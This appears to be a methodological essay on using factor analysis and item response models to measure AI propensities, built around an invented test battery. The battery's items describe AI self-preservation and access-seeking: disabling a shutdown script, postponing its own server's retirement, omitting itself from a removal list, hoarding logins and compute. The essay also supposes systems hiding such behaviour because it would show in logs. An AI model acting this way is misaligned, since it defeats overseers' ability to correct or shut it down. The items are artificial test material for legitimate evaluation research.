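Psychologists met this problem in 1941. J. P. Guilford analysed a test of pitch discrimination whose ten parts asked listeners to tell apart tones differing by anything from 30 cycles per second down to half a cycle. He found three factors (the factor analyst's word for latent dimensions) and accepted that they were distinct abilities, though he could not say what they were. Bond (1994), in *Too Many Factors in Factor Analysis?*, prefers an explanation that George Ferguson published a few months after Guilford: the more levels of difficulty a set of items has, the more factors their correlations will show. Guilford's factors had their strongest loadings at different levels of difficulty, which is what Ferguson's account predicts. (An item's loading is its correlation with the factor, at least when the factors are uncorrelated.)

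McDonald (1967) explained in general terms how such "difficulty factors" arise in *Nonlinear Factor Analysis*. Ordinary factor analysis assumes that the probability of the keyed option rises linearly with the trait, but the real relation is a curve. For a severe item, the curve is flat over most respondents and then climbs. For a mild item, it climbs and then flattens. A straight line fits both curves imperfectly, with errors in opposite directions. A second factor can make up for these errors, so it measures curvature.

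In the example with no noise, the number of mild keyed choices minus the number of severe ones is 0 for the weakest respondents, 10 for the middle group and 0 for the strongest. A plot of this difference against the total score forms an arch, as it would with peaked items. According to McDonald, an analyst can recognise a difficulty factor because the loadings on it follow the items' averages. When he analysed Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test, the loadings on one factor were a linear function of the items' averages, and he showed that this factor corresponded to the squared term in a one-trait model.

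McDonald, however, mentions two comparisons from 1958 in which phi produced no extra factors, and suggests that the data may have been far from the perfect ordering of items that the early arguments assumed. The noisy examples above are consistent with this, since their second dimension disappears when the items are only moderately far apart.

He also warned that easy and difficult tasks may differ in kind. This is a serious possibility for a propensity battery, because severe keyed options usually break an explicit rule and mild ones usually don't. A factor that separates them could therefore reflect either their popularity or a separate willingness to break rules, and statistics alone can't show which. It would help to write some items whose keyed option is popular but breaks a minor rule, and some whose keyed option is unpopular but breaks none, and then see which items group together.

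### How far tetrachoric correlations help

In *Factor Pattern of Test Items and Tests*, Wherry and Gaylord (1944) argued that researchers should use tetrachoric correlations for all factor analysis of items. A tetrachoric correlation estimates how strongly the unobserved, continuous leanings behind the answers to two items are correlated. It assumes that these leanings are normally distributed and that a respondent chooses the keyed option when its leaning passes the item's threshold.

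The estimate takes two steps, which Takayama and Shimizu describe for language models. The analyst first sets each item's threshold from its share of zeros. The threshold is 1.28 for a severe item, because 90% of a normal distribution lies below that value, and −1.28 for a mild item. For each pair of items, the analyst then finds the correlation between the two leanings that makes the four observed counts most probable. In the example with no noise, this correlation is 1 for every pair, so the only nonzero eigenvalue is 20.

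A 2PL fitted to all the answers handles popularity much as tetrachoric factor analysis does, by giving each item its own difficulty. The psychologist Daniel Bauer and a co-author give formulas for converting the parameters of one model into those of the other. A loading of λ on a tetrachoric factor corresponds to a discrimination of about 1.7λ / √(1 − λ²).

If the mild and severe leanings were unrelated, 9 respondents in 100 would take both keyed options, and if they were perfectly related, 10 would. Because the difference is only one respondent in 100, an estimate of the relation from two such items is too imprecise to be of much use unless the sample is large.

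Tetrachoric correlations also depend on the assumed shape of the curve. Suppose one trait fixes every answer, but the judge who scores the transcripts gets one in twenty wrong at random. Severe items then have a keyed rate of 14%, and nearly a third of those keyed answers are mistakes. The tetrachoric correlation is about 0.86 between two severe items or two mild ones, but only about 0.18 between a mild item and a severe one. The two largest eigenvalues are 10.5 and 6.9, so the difficulty factor returns at almost full strength. A one-dimensional 2PL model can't reproduce these correlations either, because it assumes that very weak respondents almost never score 1 and very strong ones almost always do. The four-parameter logistic model lets the curve level off above 0 and below 1, and with a floor of 0.05 and a ceiling of 0.95 it needs only one dimension here.

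*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) contains some warning signs. Moran and Whiting asked 20 language models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, then correlated the models' yes-or-no replies. In this analysis the models are the items, and a model that nearly always says yes is like a mild item. On two benchmarks the tetrachoric matrix had sizeable negative eigenvalues, which Moran and Whiting take as a sign that the leanings are not normally distributed. Sampling error can also cause negative eigenvalues, because the analyst estimates each correlation from its own pair of items. Moran and Whiting treat their factor results for these benchmarks, and for a third with similar problems, as exploratory. On the factual benchmarks, models with extreme yes-rates had unusually low loadings, and Moran and Whiting conclude that the true number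 of dimensions is probably lower than the eigenvalues suggest.

*Refactor Analysis* (2026) compares several correlation coefficients by how well a factor model built from each one predicts held-out responses, and the best one varies by dataset. An analyst who finds two dimensions with phi and one with tetrachorics should report both results and check the items' popularity before interpreting either.

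### Agreement that comes from the items

So far the spread of difficulties has made one trait look like two. It can also make systems with nothing in common look alike.

Suppose no trait underlies the answers to the same ten mild and ten severe items. Every respondent takes each mild keyed option with probability 0.9 and each severe one with probability 0.1, independently. Once the popularity of the items is known, knowing that a system took one keyed option does not help predict whether it will take another. The columns of the matrix are uncorrelated, so fitting an item response model reveals no dimension. Yet any two respondents will agree on 82% of the items on average (0.9² + 0.1²), and their two rows of answers will correlate at 0.64 on average. An observer who knew only that each respondent takes half of the keyed options overall would expect 50% agreement, so on seeing 82% she might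 well decide that the systems share a goal.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much this matters with real models. Earlier studies reported that language models agree more than independent models should, which is called monoculture. Those studies calculated expected agreement mainly from each model's accuracy. Jo and colleagues compared two of these baselines with two item response models, one that gave every question the same difficulty and one that gave each its own. For each version, they subtracted the predicted probabilities from the actual answers and correlated the remainders between every pair of language models.

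They did this for 72 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and for 451 mostly open models on 11,994 harder ones. Many leftover correlations were strongly positive under the baselines that ignore difficulty, but they shrank substantially when questions had separate difficulties, and some became slightly negative. Much of the apparent agreement could come from models succeeding on the same easy questions and failing on the same hard ones. Similarly, Moran and Whiting found that the link between models' confidence and their performance collapsed once they removed the questions on which all the models agreed.

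Weak leftover correlations do not show that the models are independent. Jo and colleagues also fitted the statistical model with separate difficulties to OpenAI's models alone, which presumably share much of their design and training, and the leftover correlations were little more than noise. When the researchers added other companies' models to the fit, correlations among the OpenAI models appeared. They found the same pattern with 40 random forests, a type of classifier, trained to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The forests looked unrelated until the researchers added other kinds of model to the sample.

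Researchers estimate a question's difficulty from the same answers they use to look for shared mistakes. If all the models in a sample make the same mistake, the question gets a very high difficulty estimate. Only models that behave differently can show that the question is hard because of something about this family of models, rather than hard in general. Monoculture therefore becomes harder to measure as more of the models in the sample share the same mistakes.

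Adding latent dimensions explains even more of the agreement. Jo and colleagues prove that, for any pattern of agreement, some set of latent probabilities makes the models' answers independent. In their data, the leftover correlations moved toward zero as they added dimensions. With two dimensions, the 451 models formed two clusters that corresponded more closely to who had built the models than to which subjects they were good at. The researchers concluded that a second dimension was unsuitable for the baseline in this case, because it absorbed the shared origins they were trying to detect.

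Anyone testing for a common goal needs to be equally careful about what they treat as background, because the latent dimension or the item difficulties may already capture that goal. Low leftover correlations are therefore not evidence against a common goal.

### Why a goal that every system shares leaves no dimension

The 2PL's probabilities depend only on a(θ − b), so they stay the same if every respondent's θ and every item's b rise by 1. Because the analyst sets the average θ to 0, a stronger pull toward access in every system will show up as lower item difficulties.

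Item 1, for example, has a difficulty of 0.5, and an average system renews with probability 0.32. If next year's systems all have a pull one unit stronger, the average system will renew with probability 0.68. But if the analyst fits next year's systems by themselves, their average θ is 0 again, item 1 has a difficulty of −0.5, and the spread along θ is unchanged. She would see the change in θ only by fitting both years together with the same item parameters, or by looking at the raw percentages.

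If the systems also become more alike, the dimension becomes harder to detect. Analysts set the standard deviation of θ to 1, so halving the true spread among systems halves every discrimination. When all systems have the same pull, the discriminations are zero and the model cannot detect a dimension, however strong the pull is.

If every respondent takes the keyed option on an item, the item's scores have no variance. Its correlation with any other item is then 0/0, and no finite difficulty fits it best because a lower one always fits slightly better. Analysts drop such items for good technical reasons, but the dropped items aren't a random sample. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) fitted item response models to the answers of 114 models on 20,986 benchmark items, and first removed 1,685 items on which every generative model gave the same answer.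 Safety questions made up a large share of the removed items. In a propensity battery, the dropped items could be the ones on which every system does something worrying.

To find a goal of this kind, an evaluator has to compare conditions or add different respondents. If every system claims the spare computing credit in item 7, she can write a version in which claiming it brings no extra resources. If the rate then falls from 100% to 20%, the resources matter to the systems, even though item 7 contributed nothing to any latent dimension. She can also add systems that may lack the goal, such as models from before a particular stage of training. If they decline the credit, responses to item 7 vary again and the item can be included when fitting the model.

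### What a discrimination can mean

A high discrimination suggests that an item is a good indicator of the dimension. But the items themselves define the dimension, and a few near-copies can take it over. Suppose 16 varied items correlate with one another at 0.1, and four more are rewordings of a single question. The four correlate at 0.9 with each other and at 0.1 with the rest. The first principal component, the weighted sum of items with the greatest variance, correlates at 0.91 with each of the four rewordings and only 0.23 with each of the other 16. With one version of the repeated question instead of four, all 17 items would correlate with it equally, at 0.39. The analyst would describe the four rewordings as the best measures of the common goal, when she has really measured one question four times. (Items that share a scenario can inflate one another's discriminations in a milder way.)

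Discriminations also depend on which respondents are in the sample. If persona prompts double the spread of respondents, a discrimination of 1.5 will become 3.0 on the new scale, even if no respondent has changed its behaviour. An item may have a lower discrimination in a second study only because that sample was more uniform. With few respondents, very high and very low estimates can also arise by chance.

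An item may have low discrimination because its wording is ambiguous, because systems fail the task before they reach the choice, or because its response curve rises and then falls. The item may also measure something real that the rest of the battery doesn't, in which case deleting it removes evidence of a second dimension.

A negative discrimination means that systems with a higher θ choose the keyed option less often. A reversed key is the first explanation to check. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter simulates a test with four reversed items and four that respondents answer at random. When all the items are ranked by how well they correlate with the rest of the test, these eight come last. The chapter also reports a study of nine real benchmarks in which experts found that as many as 42 of the 50 questions this kind of check ranked most suspicious were invalid.

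Land and Bikel looked for wrong answer keys on a larger scale, using the fact that stronger models do worse on a question whose key is wrong. Ranking items from the lowest 2PL discrimination upward worked well at first, since 95% of the first 100 were mislabelled. Over the first 200, precision fell to 72.5%. They did better by fitting each item twice with the four-parameter model. In one fit, very strong models always match the key, and in the other they never do. The difference between the two fits gave 95% precision over the first 200. (A language model supplied the verdicts on which labels were wrong, after comparing the judgements of several strong models.)

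A negative discrimination is harder to explain in a propensity battery because there are no correct answers to check against. The evaluators may have misjudged what the keyed option offers. But the key may also be right, and systems with a strong pull toward access may be avoiding the option because it would look bad in the logs. Reversing every item with a negative discrimination would hide this avoidance. Deleting those items is no safer, because removing enough items can make even random data fit, according to the Stanford chapter.

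### Reading an item-parameter table

Suppose the invented battery, given to 100 respondents, produces these results for seven of its items:

| Item | Keyed option | Keyed rate | Difficulty (b) | Discrimination (a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Renew a login that is due to lapse | 37% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 7 | Claim spare computing credit | 100% | none | none |
| 10 | Disable the shutdown script | 5% | 2.5 | 1.5 |
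| 13 | Leave its own role off the removal list | 43% | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| 14 | Omit its own role when drafting the removal list | 43% | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| 18 | Save the shift notes in its own workspace | 55% | −1.0 | 0.2 |
| 20 | Send the customer file to the archive | 57% | 0.4 | −0.9 |

1. Start with the keyed rates, and put back any items that the software dropped. Item 7 needs a control version of the kind described above before anyone can say whether the systems want the credit.

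2. Look at the signs of the discriminations. For item 20, read the transcripts. If only human staff can open the archive, sending the file there gives up access, and the key is wrong. Correct it for that reason, record the change, and check it on fresh responses. It is also worth finding out what the software does with negative values. A routine from NAG, a supplier of numerical software, automatically reverses such items before it calculates respondents' scores.

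3. Read the items with the highest discriminations next to each other. Items 13 and 14 are the same question in different words. Remove one and refit. If the discrimination of the other drops sharply and the respondents change order, the dimension was mostly about the removal list.

4. Don't interpret the difficulty of an item that barely discriminates. Item 18 has a keyed rate of 55%, and its difficulty is −1.0 only because its discrimination is 0.2. With a discrimination of 0.05 and the same keyed rate, the difficulty would be about −4.

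5. Then look at how the difficulties are spread. Only five respondents took the keyed option on item 10, so its discrimination of 1.5 rests almost entirely on those five. If many items sit at the two extremes, treat any second dimension with suspicion and plot its loadings against the keyed rates.

6. If the loadings do follow the keyed rates, simulate. Generate a few hundred artificial response matrices from the fitted one-dimensional model, with the same items and the same number of respondents, and run the same factor analysis on each. Shuffling every column of the real matrix is a common alternative, but it destroys the first dimension along with the second, so it can't show how large a second eigenvalue one trait would produce by itself. If the real second eigenvalue is no larger than most of the simulated ones, a single trait and the spread of difficulties are enough to account for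 it.

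## Fitting more than one latent dimension

If the second eigenvalue is larger than nearly all of the simulated ones, a single trait and the spread of difficulties can't account for it, and the analyst needs a model in which two latent dimensions affect the choices. Multidimensional item response theory (MIRT) provides such models, but the responses don't determine where to draw the axes, and some pairs of traits never show up as two dimensions.

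### The compensatory model

The most common MIRT model extends the 2PL by giving each item one discrimination for each dimension:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)))

McKinley and Reckase introduced the multidimensional two-parameter logistic model in 1983. *The Interpretation and Application of Multidimensional Item Response Theory Models* (Reckase, 1989) explains how to describe its items. An intercept d replaces the difficulty b. With one dimension, d equals −ab, where a is the discrimination. A higher d makes the keyed option more likely for every respondent.

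In item 1, a system might renew its lapsing login because it is inclined to keep access (θ₁), or because it is diligent and wants to be able to answer questions about the report (θ₂). Suppose the item has discriminations of 1.2 on θ₁ and 0.9 on θ₂, and an intercept of −0.75. A system that is average on both traits (θ₁ = θ₂ = 0) renews with probability 0.32. Raising θ₁ to 1 increases the probability to 0.61, as does raising θ₂ to 1.33 instead. Psychometricians call the model compensatory because a high value on one dimension can make up for a low value on the other.

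Three numbers summarise an item of this kind:

- Overall discrimination is √(a₁² + a₂²), which here is √(1.44 + 0.81) = 1.5.
- Overall difficulty is −d divided by the overall discrimination, or 0.75 / 1.5 = 0.5.
- Direction is the angle whose cosine is a₁ divided by the overall discrimination. Here the cosine is 0.8, so the item points about 37 degrees away from the θ₁ axis, toward the θ₂ axis.

If each respondent is a point on a plane, respondents with the same probability of renewing lie on a straight line, and the lines for different probabilities are parallel. The item's direction is at right angles to these lines, and the probability rises fastest in that direction. The 50% line is 0.5 units from the average respondent in this direction, at θ₁ = 0.4 and θ₂ = 0.3. Along this path, the item behaves exactly like a 2PL item with a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0.5, the values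 that item 1 had in the one-dimensional model.

Moving along one of the lines doesn't change the response probability. If θ₁ falls by 0.6 and θ₂ rises by 0.8, the first term falls by 0.72 and the second rises by 0.72, so their sum stays the same. Because an item can distinguish respondents well in one direction and not at all in another, Reckase measures its information separately for each direction.

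### Acts that need both inclination and ability

Adding the two terms makes sense when either trait is a sufficient reason to renew a login. It makes less sense for disabling a shutdown script, because a system must be inclined to do it and also able to find and edit the script. The noncompensatory model multiplies two probabilities instead:

P = σ(a₁(θ₁ − b₁)) × σ(a₂(θ₂ − b₂))

where σ is the S-shaped curve of the 2PL. Reckase prefers the name "multiplicative", because some compensation remains. More inclination still raises the probability, but only up to the limit that ability sets.

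To compare the models, let θ₁ be the inclination to resist shutdown and θ₂ the technical ability, and keep the discriminations at 1.2 and 0.9. Setting b₁ to −0.22 and b₂ to −0.30 makes each factor 0.57 for an average respondent, so P is 0.32 in both models. The models differ for a system with a strong inclination (θ₁ = 2) and poor ability (θ₂ = −2). In the compensatory model, the sum is 2.4 − 1.8 − 0.75 = −0.15, and P is 0.46. In the noncompensatory model, the factors are 0.94 and 0.18, and P is 0.17.

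| Inclination (θ₁) | Ability (θ₂) | Compensatory | Noncompensatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.83 |

If the noncompensatory model is right, a system that is strongly inclined to disable the script but has little skill at doing so will rarely succeed, and its scores of zero will look like restraint. A dimension fitted to many such items will partly measure capability. The simplest precaution is to test the ability separately by instructing each system to edit a similar script. If a system fails that test, the item can be treated as uninformative about it.

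Total scores are little help in choosing between the models. Reckase matched 20 items under each model and generated answers from 2,000 simulated people. The two distributions of total scores were nearly the same. Expected scores differed substantially only for people whose positions on the two dimensions were more than one unit apart. He then fitted a general formula that contains both models:

P = exp(f₁ + f₂) / (1 + exp(f₁ + f₂) + μ(exp(f₁) + exp(f₂)))

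Here f₁ is a₁(θ₁ − b₁), f₂ is the same expression for the second dimension, and μ is 0 for the compensatory model and 1 for the multiplicative one. The estimates of μ identified the correct model in all ten simulated data sets. But he gave the procedure everyone's true positions, which an analyst with real data wouldn't know.

Noncompensatory reasoning is already common in the evaluation of AI capabilities. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate systems and tasks on the same scales. In their example, a system with ability levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its surplus on the third ability can't make up for its shortfall on the second. In *Position*, Jo and Wilson (2026) describe models that treat each skill as present or absent. An "AND" version requires every skill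 the question involves, and an "OR" version requires any one of them. Both allow for slips and lucky guesses.

### Rotation and the constraints that identify a solution

A compensatory model with two dimensions has no unique pair of axes. Suppose the analyst turns the axes by 37 degrees, so that each respondent's new coordinates are

θ₁′ = 0.8θ₁ + 0.6θ₂ and θ₂′ = −0.6θ₁ + 0.8θ₂

and turns the items' discriminations in the same way. Item 1 changes from (1.2, 0.9) to (1.5, 0). Every probability in the matrix stays the same. If the original coordinates were normally distributed and uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1, the new ones are too. The responses therefore can't favour either version, although item 1 seems to draw on two traits in the first and only one in the second.

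Reckase compared estimation programs on simulated data by checking how well each one reproduced the response matrix. He didn't compare their item parameters with the true ones, because a program could find an excellent solution but report it on different axes from those used to generate the data.

The analyst has to add constraints to get a single answer. Fixing each dimension's mean at 0 and its standard deviation at 1 settles the location and scale, as in the one-dimensional model. If the two dimensions are uncorrelated, fixing one discrimination at zero stops the rotation. K uncorrelated dimensions require K(K − 1)/2 zeros, arranged so that the first item draws on one dimension, the second on two, and so on. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this arrangement, known as echelon constraints, when they fitted MIRT models directly to their safety items. The analyst must also choose which end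 of each axis is positive.

Such a zero is only a convention. If the analyst fixes item 1's second discrimination at zero, the first axis becomes whatever item 1 measures, which in this example is a blend of pull and diligence.

#### Exploratory and confirmatory fits

In an exploratory fit, every item can depend on every dimension, except where a few discriminations are fixed at zero to identify the solution. The analyst then usually rotates the solution to make it easier to interpret, for example so that most items have one large discrimination and one close to zero. Some rotations keep the dimensions uncorrelated, while others, such as the oblimin rotation that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied to their benchmark-level estimates, let them correlate. Rotation doesn't change how well the model fits, so an easily interpreted rotated solution is no evidence that the dimensions correspond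 to real motives.

In a confirmatory fit, the analyst decides from the items' content, before seeing the results, which items draw on which dimensions. For example, claiming spare computing credit when no work is left to run should reflect a pull toward resources but not diligence, while rechecking the figures in a report should reflect diligence alone. The analyst therefore sets the first item's loading on diligence and the second item's loading on the pull toward resources to zero. If the two dimensions are allowed to correlate, these two zeros are enough to fix the axes.

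Any further zeros are predictions that the data can contradict. With 20 items and two dimensions, an exploratory model has 59 free parameters: 40 discriminations and 20 intercepts, less the one discrimination fixed at zero. A model that assigns each item to just one dimension has 41, including the correlation between the dimensions. If the smaller model predicts the responses about as well, the analyst has some support for the assignment. (The testlet model is a special case of confirmatory MIRT in which each scenario has a dimension of its own.)

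This kind of test doesn't apply to the zeros that fix the axes. Suppose diligent systems do claim spare credit, perhaps in case more work arrives. With only the minimum two zeros, the model will fit exactly as well as before, but the "pull" axis will include some diligence.

### What a correlation between dimensions means

If pull and diligence correlate at 0.64 in a confirmatory fit, systems with a stronger pull tend to be more diligent. The correlation doesn't mean that the two dimensions are 64% the same goal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a similar correlation, 0.65, between refusal strictness and contextual harm.

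Several arrangements would produce the same number:

- One shared cause could account for 64% of the variation in each trait.
- Diligence could itself increase the pull toward access, and account for about 41% of its variation (0.64 squared).
- The sample could mix two generations of models. If the older half averages −0.8 on both traits and the newer half averages +0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.6 within each half, the overall correlation is 0.64 even if the traits are unrelated within each generation.

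The analyst can check for two generations by fitting the model to each separately, but can't tell from the response matrix whether the two traits share a cause or one directly affects the other. In either case, the shared element may not be a goal, since a training method that rewards persistence could strengthen both traits without giving the system any further aim.

A correlation near zero doesn't show that the dimensions reflect separate goals either. Every system in the sample might want its supervisors' approval, but some may have learned that supervisors value thorough reports, and others that they value a system that is always available. The first group would be diligent and the second would keep its access, so the two dimensions could be uncorrelated or even negatively correlated although all the systems have the same goal.

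Correlations also affect the item summaries. Morillo-Cuadrado and Luzardo-Verde (2025), in *A Generalized Definition of Multidimensional Item Response Theory Parameters*, point out that the usual formulas assume uncorrelated dimensions. When the dimensions have standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of ρ, the overall discrimination becomes

√(a₁² + a₂² + 2ρa₁a₂)

A correlation of 0.64 between the two traits raises item 1's overall discrimination from 1.5 to about 1.9. At a correlation of 1, the two traits would be one dimension, and the overall discrimination would be 2.1, the sum of the item's two discriminations.

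### How two traits can look exactly like one

Suppose every item in the battery draws on pull and diligence in the same ratio r, so that a₂ = ra₁ for each item. Then

a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d = a₁(θ₁ + rθ₂) + d,

so every probability depends only on φ = θ₁ + rθ₂, and responses that are independent given θ₁ and θ₂ are also independent given φ.

This completes the proof that a 2PL with one dimension can exactly describe data that come from two traits. For item 1, r is 0.75. If pull and diligence are uncorrelated and normally distributed, φ has a standard deviation of 1.25. Rescaling φ to a standard deviation of 1 gives item 1 the same discrimination of 1.5 and difficulty of 0.5 that it had earlier.

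Suppose one system strongly seeks access but has average diligence (θ₁ = 1.5, θ₂ = 0), while another has an average pull toward access but is very diligent (θ₁ = 0, θ₂ = 2). Both have φ = 1.5, so both renew the login with probability 0.74, and their probabilities also match on each of the other 19 items. A developer therefore can't use this battery to learn which systems will hold on to access that is no use for the work. Even thousands of items and respondents wouldn't help as long as the ratio stays the same.

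The result doesn't depend on the logistic curve or on there being only two traits. Reckase states it in terms of contours, the lines joining respondents with the same probability on an item. If all the items have the same contours, the data have one dimension, whatever probability each item attaches to each contour. He and two colleagues used this deliberately in 1988 to build a unidimensional test out of items that each required several skills. (Under the noncompensatory model the contours are curved and usually differ between items, so an exact match is less likely.)

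Whether a trait shows up in the data also depends on the respondents. Reckase notes that the number of dimensions in the data can't exceed the number on which respondents vary, even if the items are sensitive to more. If all systems are equally diligent, or if diligence rises and falls exactly with pull, a one-dimensional model fits however much the ratio varies between items.

Real items won't all have exactly the same ratio, but if their ratios vary only a little, the second dimension is faint and hard to distinguish from noise. Fitting a one-dimensional model can also hide a second dimension. *The Use of Unidimensional Parameter Estimates of Multidimensional Items in Adaptive Testing* studied computerised tests that assume one dimension when their items measure more, and the results suggested that one-dimensional calibration tends to "filter out" the other dimensions.

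The blend can also change along the scale. Suppose the mild items, such as renewing a login, mostly reflect diligence, while the severe ones, such as disabling a shutdown script, mostly reflect pull. If the analyst fits one dimension, differences between low scores will largely reflect diligence, and differences between high scores will largely reflect pull. Reckase found that the meaning of scores changes this way whenever difficulty is related to content, and that factor analysis doesn't detect the change. He and his colleagues looked for the change in five forms of the mathematics test in the ACT, an American college admissions test. They needed two dimensions to describe the responses, and the meaning of the scores did vary.

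### Items that separate the two traits

To separate pull from diligence, the battery needs items that depend on the two traits in different ratios. The most useful items are those where the two traits favor opposite responses.

For example, suppose the report is already filed, and a colleague needs the login to answer questions about it. The system and the colleague can't both hold the login, so the system either hands it over or keeps it, and keeping it scores 1. A pull toward access makes keeping it more likely, but diligence makes it less likely, so the second discrimination, which is for diligence, is negative. The table compares this item with two others for the same two systems. All three items have an intercept of −0.75.

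| Keyed option | a₁ | a₂ | Access-seeking system | Diligent system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renew the lapsing login | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Claim credit with no work left to run | 1.5 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| Keep a login that a colleague needs | 1.2 | −0.9 | 0.74 | 0.07 |

The analyst needs software that allows negative discriminations. Ability testers often forbid them because more ability should not make a correct answer less likely, and Reckase's original definitions excluded them. Morillo-Cuadrado and Luzardo-Verde extend those definitions to items with negative discriminations, which are common in personality questionnaires.

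One opposing item isn't enough to show a second dimension. Suppose the analyst adds the colleague item to 20 items that all have item 1's ratio. Those 20 items depend only on φ, so once φ is known, their answers don't help predict the answer to the new one. One dimension still fits almost perfectly, and the new item appears to have low discrimination, about 0.3 if the traits are uncorrelated. An analyst who routinely deletes weak items would delete the only one that could have helped.

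The second dimension becomes detectable with two opposing items. If both have the parameters in the table, the tetrachoric correlation between them is about 0.44, but a one-dimensional model fitted to the other 20 items predicts about 0.03. The two items should come from different scenarios, because a shared scenario could also make their answers correlate.

Opposing items work less well when the traits are positively correlated. At a correlation of 0.64, the overall discrimination of the colleague item falls from 1.5 to 0.93, because fewer systems are high on one trait and low on the other. Adding more such systems would help, such as a model that its developer has trained specifically to be thorough. Persona prompts can also separate the traits, but the analyst would then be measuring a contrast she had created.

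To tell whether diligence contributes to the keyed choices, the analyst needs a few items that measure only diligence and others that she has good reason to think measure only pull. If she added only the diligence items in this example, the dimension fitted to the original 20 items would correlate with diligence at 0.6. That could mean either that diligence contributes to the keyed choices or that a separate trait behind those choices is correlated with diligence. Rotating the axes turns one description into the other without changing the fit.

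Some analysts avoid choosing axes. *Unidimensional calibrations and interpretations of composite traits for multidimensional tests* describes a compromise in which the analyst groups items by their directions and fits a one-dimensional model to each group. The scores are easier to estimate, but each is still a blend, and the analyst can't tell what is in the blend from the items in that group.

Opposing items test only the rival explanation they were written to test. Suppose the colleague item and others like it show that diligence plays no part in the keyed choices. A tendency to disregard company policy could still explain those choices. Ruling that out would take another set of items, in which a system can keep its access only by following a rule it would otherwise tend to break.

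## Items that share a scenario

Two items can also stay correlated because they belong to the same scenario. Items 9 to 12 of the invented battery all follow from one notice that the system's server will be retired on Friday. Suppose two systems have the same average pull toward access (θ = 0), but one reads the notice as routine and the other suspects it was sent by mistake. That suspicion makes the second system more likely to postpone the shutdown and to choose the keyed option on the other three items. The two systems may still behave identically on items about logins and customer files.

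Suppose items 11 and 12 both have a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0.5. Within their shared scenario, suspicion has the same effect as raising θ by one unit, and calm acceptance has the same effect as lowering it by one. At θ = 0, a suspicious system then takes each keyed option with probability 0.68, and an accepting one with probability 0.10. If half the systems are of each kind, an analyst who knows only that a system has θ = 0 should estimate a 0.39 probability that it takes the keyed option on item 12. If she then learns that it took the keyed option on item 11, she should raise her estimate to 0.61. Under local independence, learning its response to item 11 would not change her estimate.

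Examiners know this problem from reading tests, where several questions follow one passage. They call such a group of items a testlet. A pupil who knows a lot about whales will do better on all five questions about a whaling passage than her general reading ability would predict.

### Shared readings and carried-over answers

*A Graphical Diagnostic Classification Model* (Kang, Liu and Ying, 2017) describes two kinds of local dependence, which Chen and Thissen had distinguished twenty years earlier. Underlying dependence comes from an extra latent variable that affects only one group of items. Surface dependence arises when the answer to one item influences the answer to another.

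Answers that depend on the same reading of the retirement notice show underlying dependence. Surface dependence becomes a risk when the evaluator gives a system all four server items in one conversation, because its earlier answers remain in the context. A system that has just postponed the shutdown may choose the keyed option on the next item too, or it may decline that option because it has already overstepped once.

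Carry-over between items can make identical systems look different. Suppose every system has a 50% chance of choosing the keyed option on the first item of a scenario. On each later item, it has a 50% chance of repeating its first answer and otherwise chooses at random again. With one run per system, the first answer will correlate at 0.5 with each later one, and the later answers will correlate with each other at 0.25. An analyst would wrongly infer that some systems lean toward the keyed options in this scenario and others lean away. If each system were run a hundred times, it would choose the keyed option about 50% of the time on every item.

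The simplest way to separate the two sources of correlation is to run every item in a fresh session as well. Correlations caused by earlier answers will disappear, and those caused by the system's settled reading of the scenario will remain. An evaluator can also write the first answer into the transcript, which examiners can't do with people. If a planted postponement raises the keyed rate on the later items and a planted acceptance lowers it, the difference between the two rates measures the carry-over directly.

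(Fresh sessions don't remove every direct link between items. Christensen, Makransky and Horton (2017), in *Critical Values for Yen’s Q3*, give the example of a health questionnaire that asks about walking several distances. Anyone who can walk several miles can also walk one. In the same way, a system that would postpone its shutdown by a week would presumably postpone it by a day.)

If the system will work in long sessions once deployed, the system's tendency to continue as it began (carry-over) is part of the behaviour that the developer cares about. But a session of four linked choices is then closer to one observation than four, so it makes sense to score the session as a whole.

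### The testlet model

Bradlow, Wainer and Wang (1999), in *A Bayesian Random Effects Model for Testlets*, proposed a model that allows for underlying dependence. It adds one term to a standard item response model. For the 2PL, the probability of the keyed option becomes

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ + γ − b)))

Here γ (gamma) is the testlet effect, the respondent's extra leaning toward or away from the keyed options in this scenario. Each respondent in the invented battery has five testlet effects, one per scenario. The original formula subtracts γ, but the sign makes no difference because the effects are normally distributed around zero. The model assumes the effects are unrelated to θ and to each other. Its main new output is the variance of γ in each scenario, which measures how much the systems differ there for reasons that don't carry over to other scenarios. If all five variances are zero,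 the model reduces to the ordinary 2PL.

The testlet model is a restricted form of the bifactor model, a type of confirmatory MIRT in which every item depends on one general dimension and one group dimension. To see this, let σ be the standard deviation of γ, and write γ as σu, where u has a standard deviation of 1. Then

a(θ + γ − b) = aθ + (aσ)u + d, with d = −ab

The testlet model is the compensatory model with a discrimination of a on the general dimension and aσ on the scenario's own dimension. The ratio of the second discrimination to the first is therefore σ for every item in the scenario, whereas in a bifactor model the analyst estimates the two separately for each item. For the invented battery, the 2PL has 40 parameters, the testlet model 45 and the bifactor model 60.

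Under this restriction, an item that depends strongly on the general pull must also depend strongly on the scenario. Li, Bolt and Fu objected in 2004 that the opposite often seems more reasonable. For example, disabling the shutdown script may depend mainly on a system's general pull, while asking whether the retirement date is correct may depend mainly on how the system read the notice. In *Application of the Bi-Factor Multidimensional Item Response Theory Model to Testlet-Based Tests*, DeMars (2006) compared the two models on answers from 5,000 students to each of two tests in PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds. The bifactor model fitted significantly better on both. On the mathematics test, freeing the ratios improved the fit far more than adding the testlet effects had.

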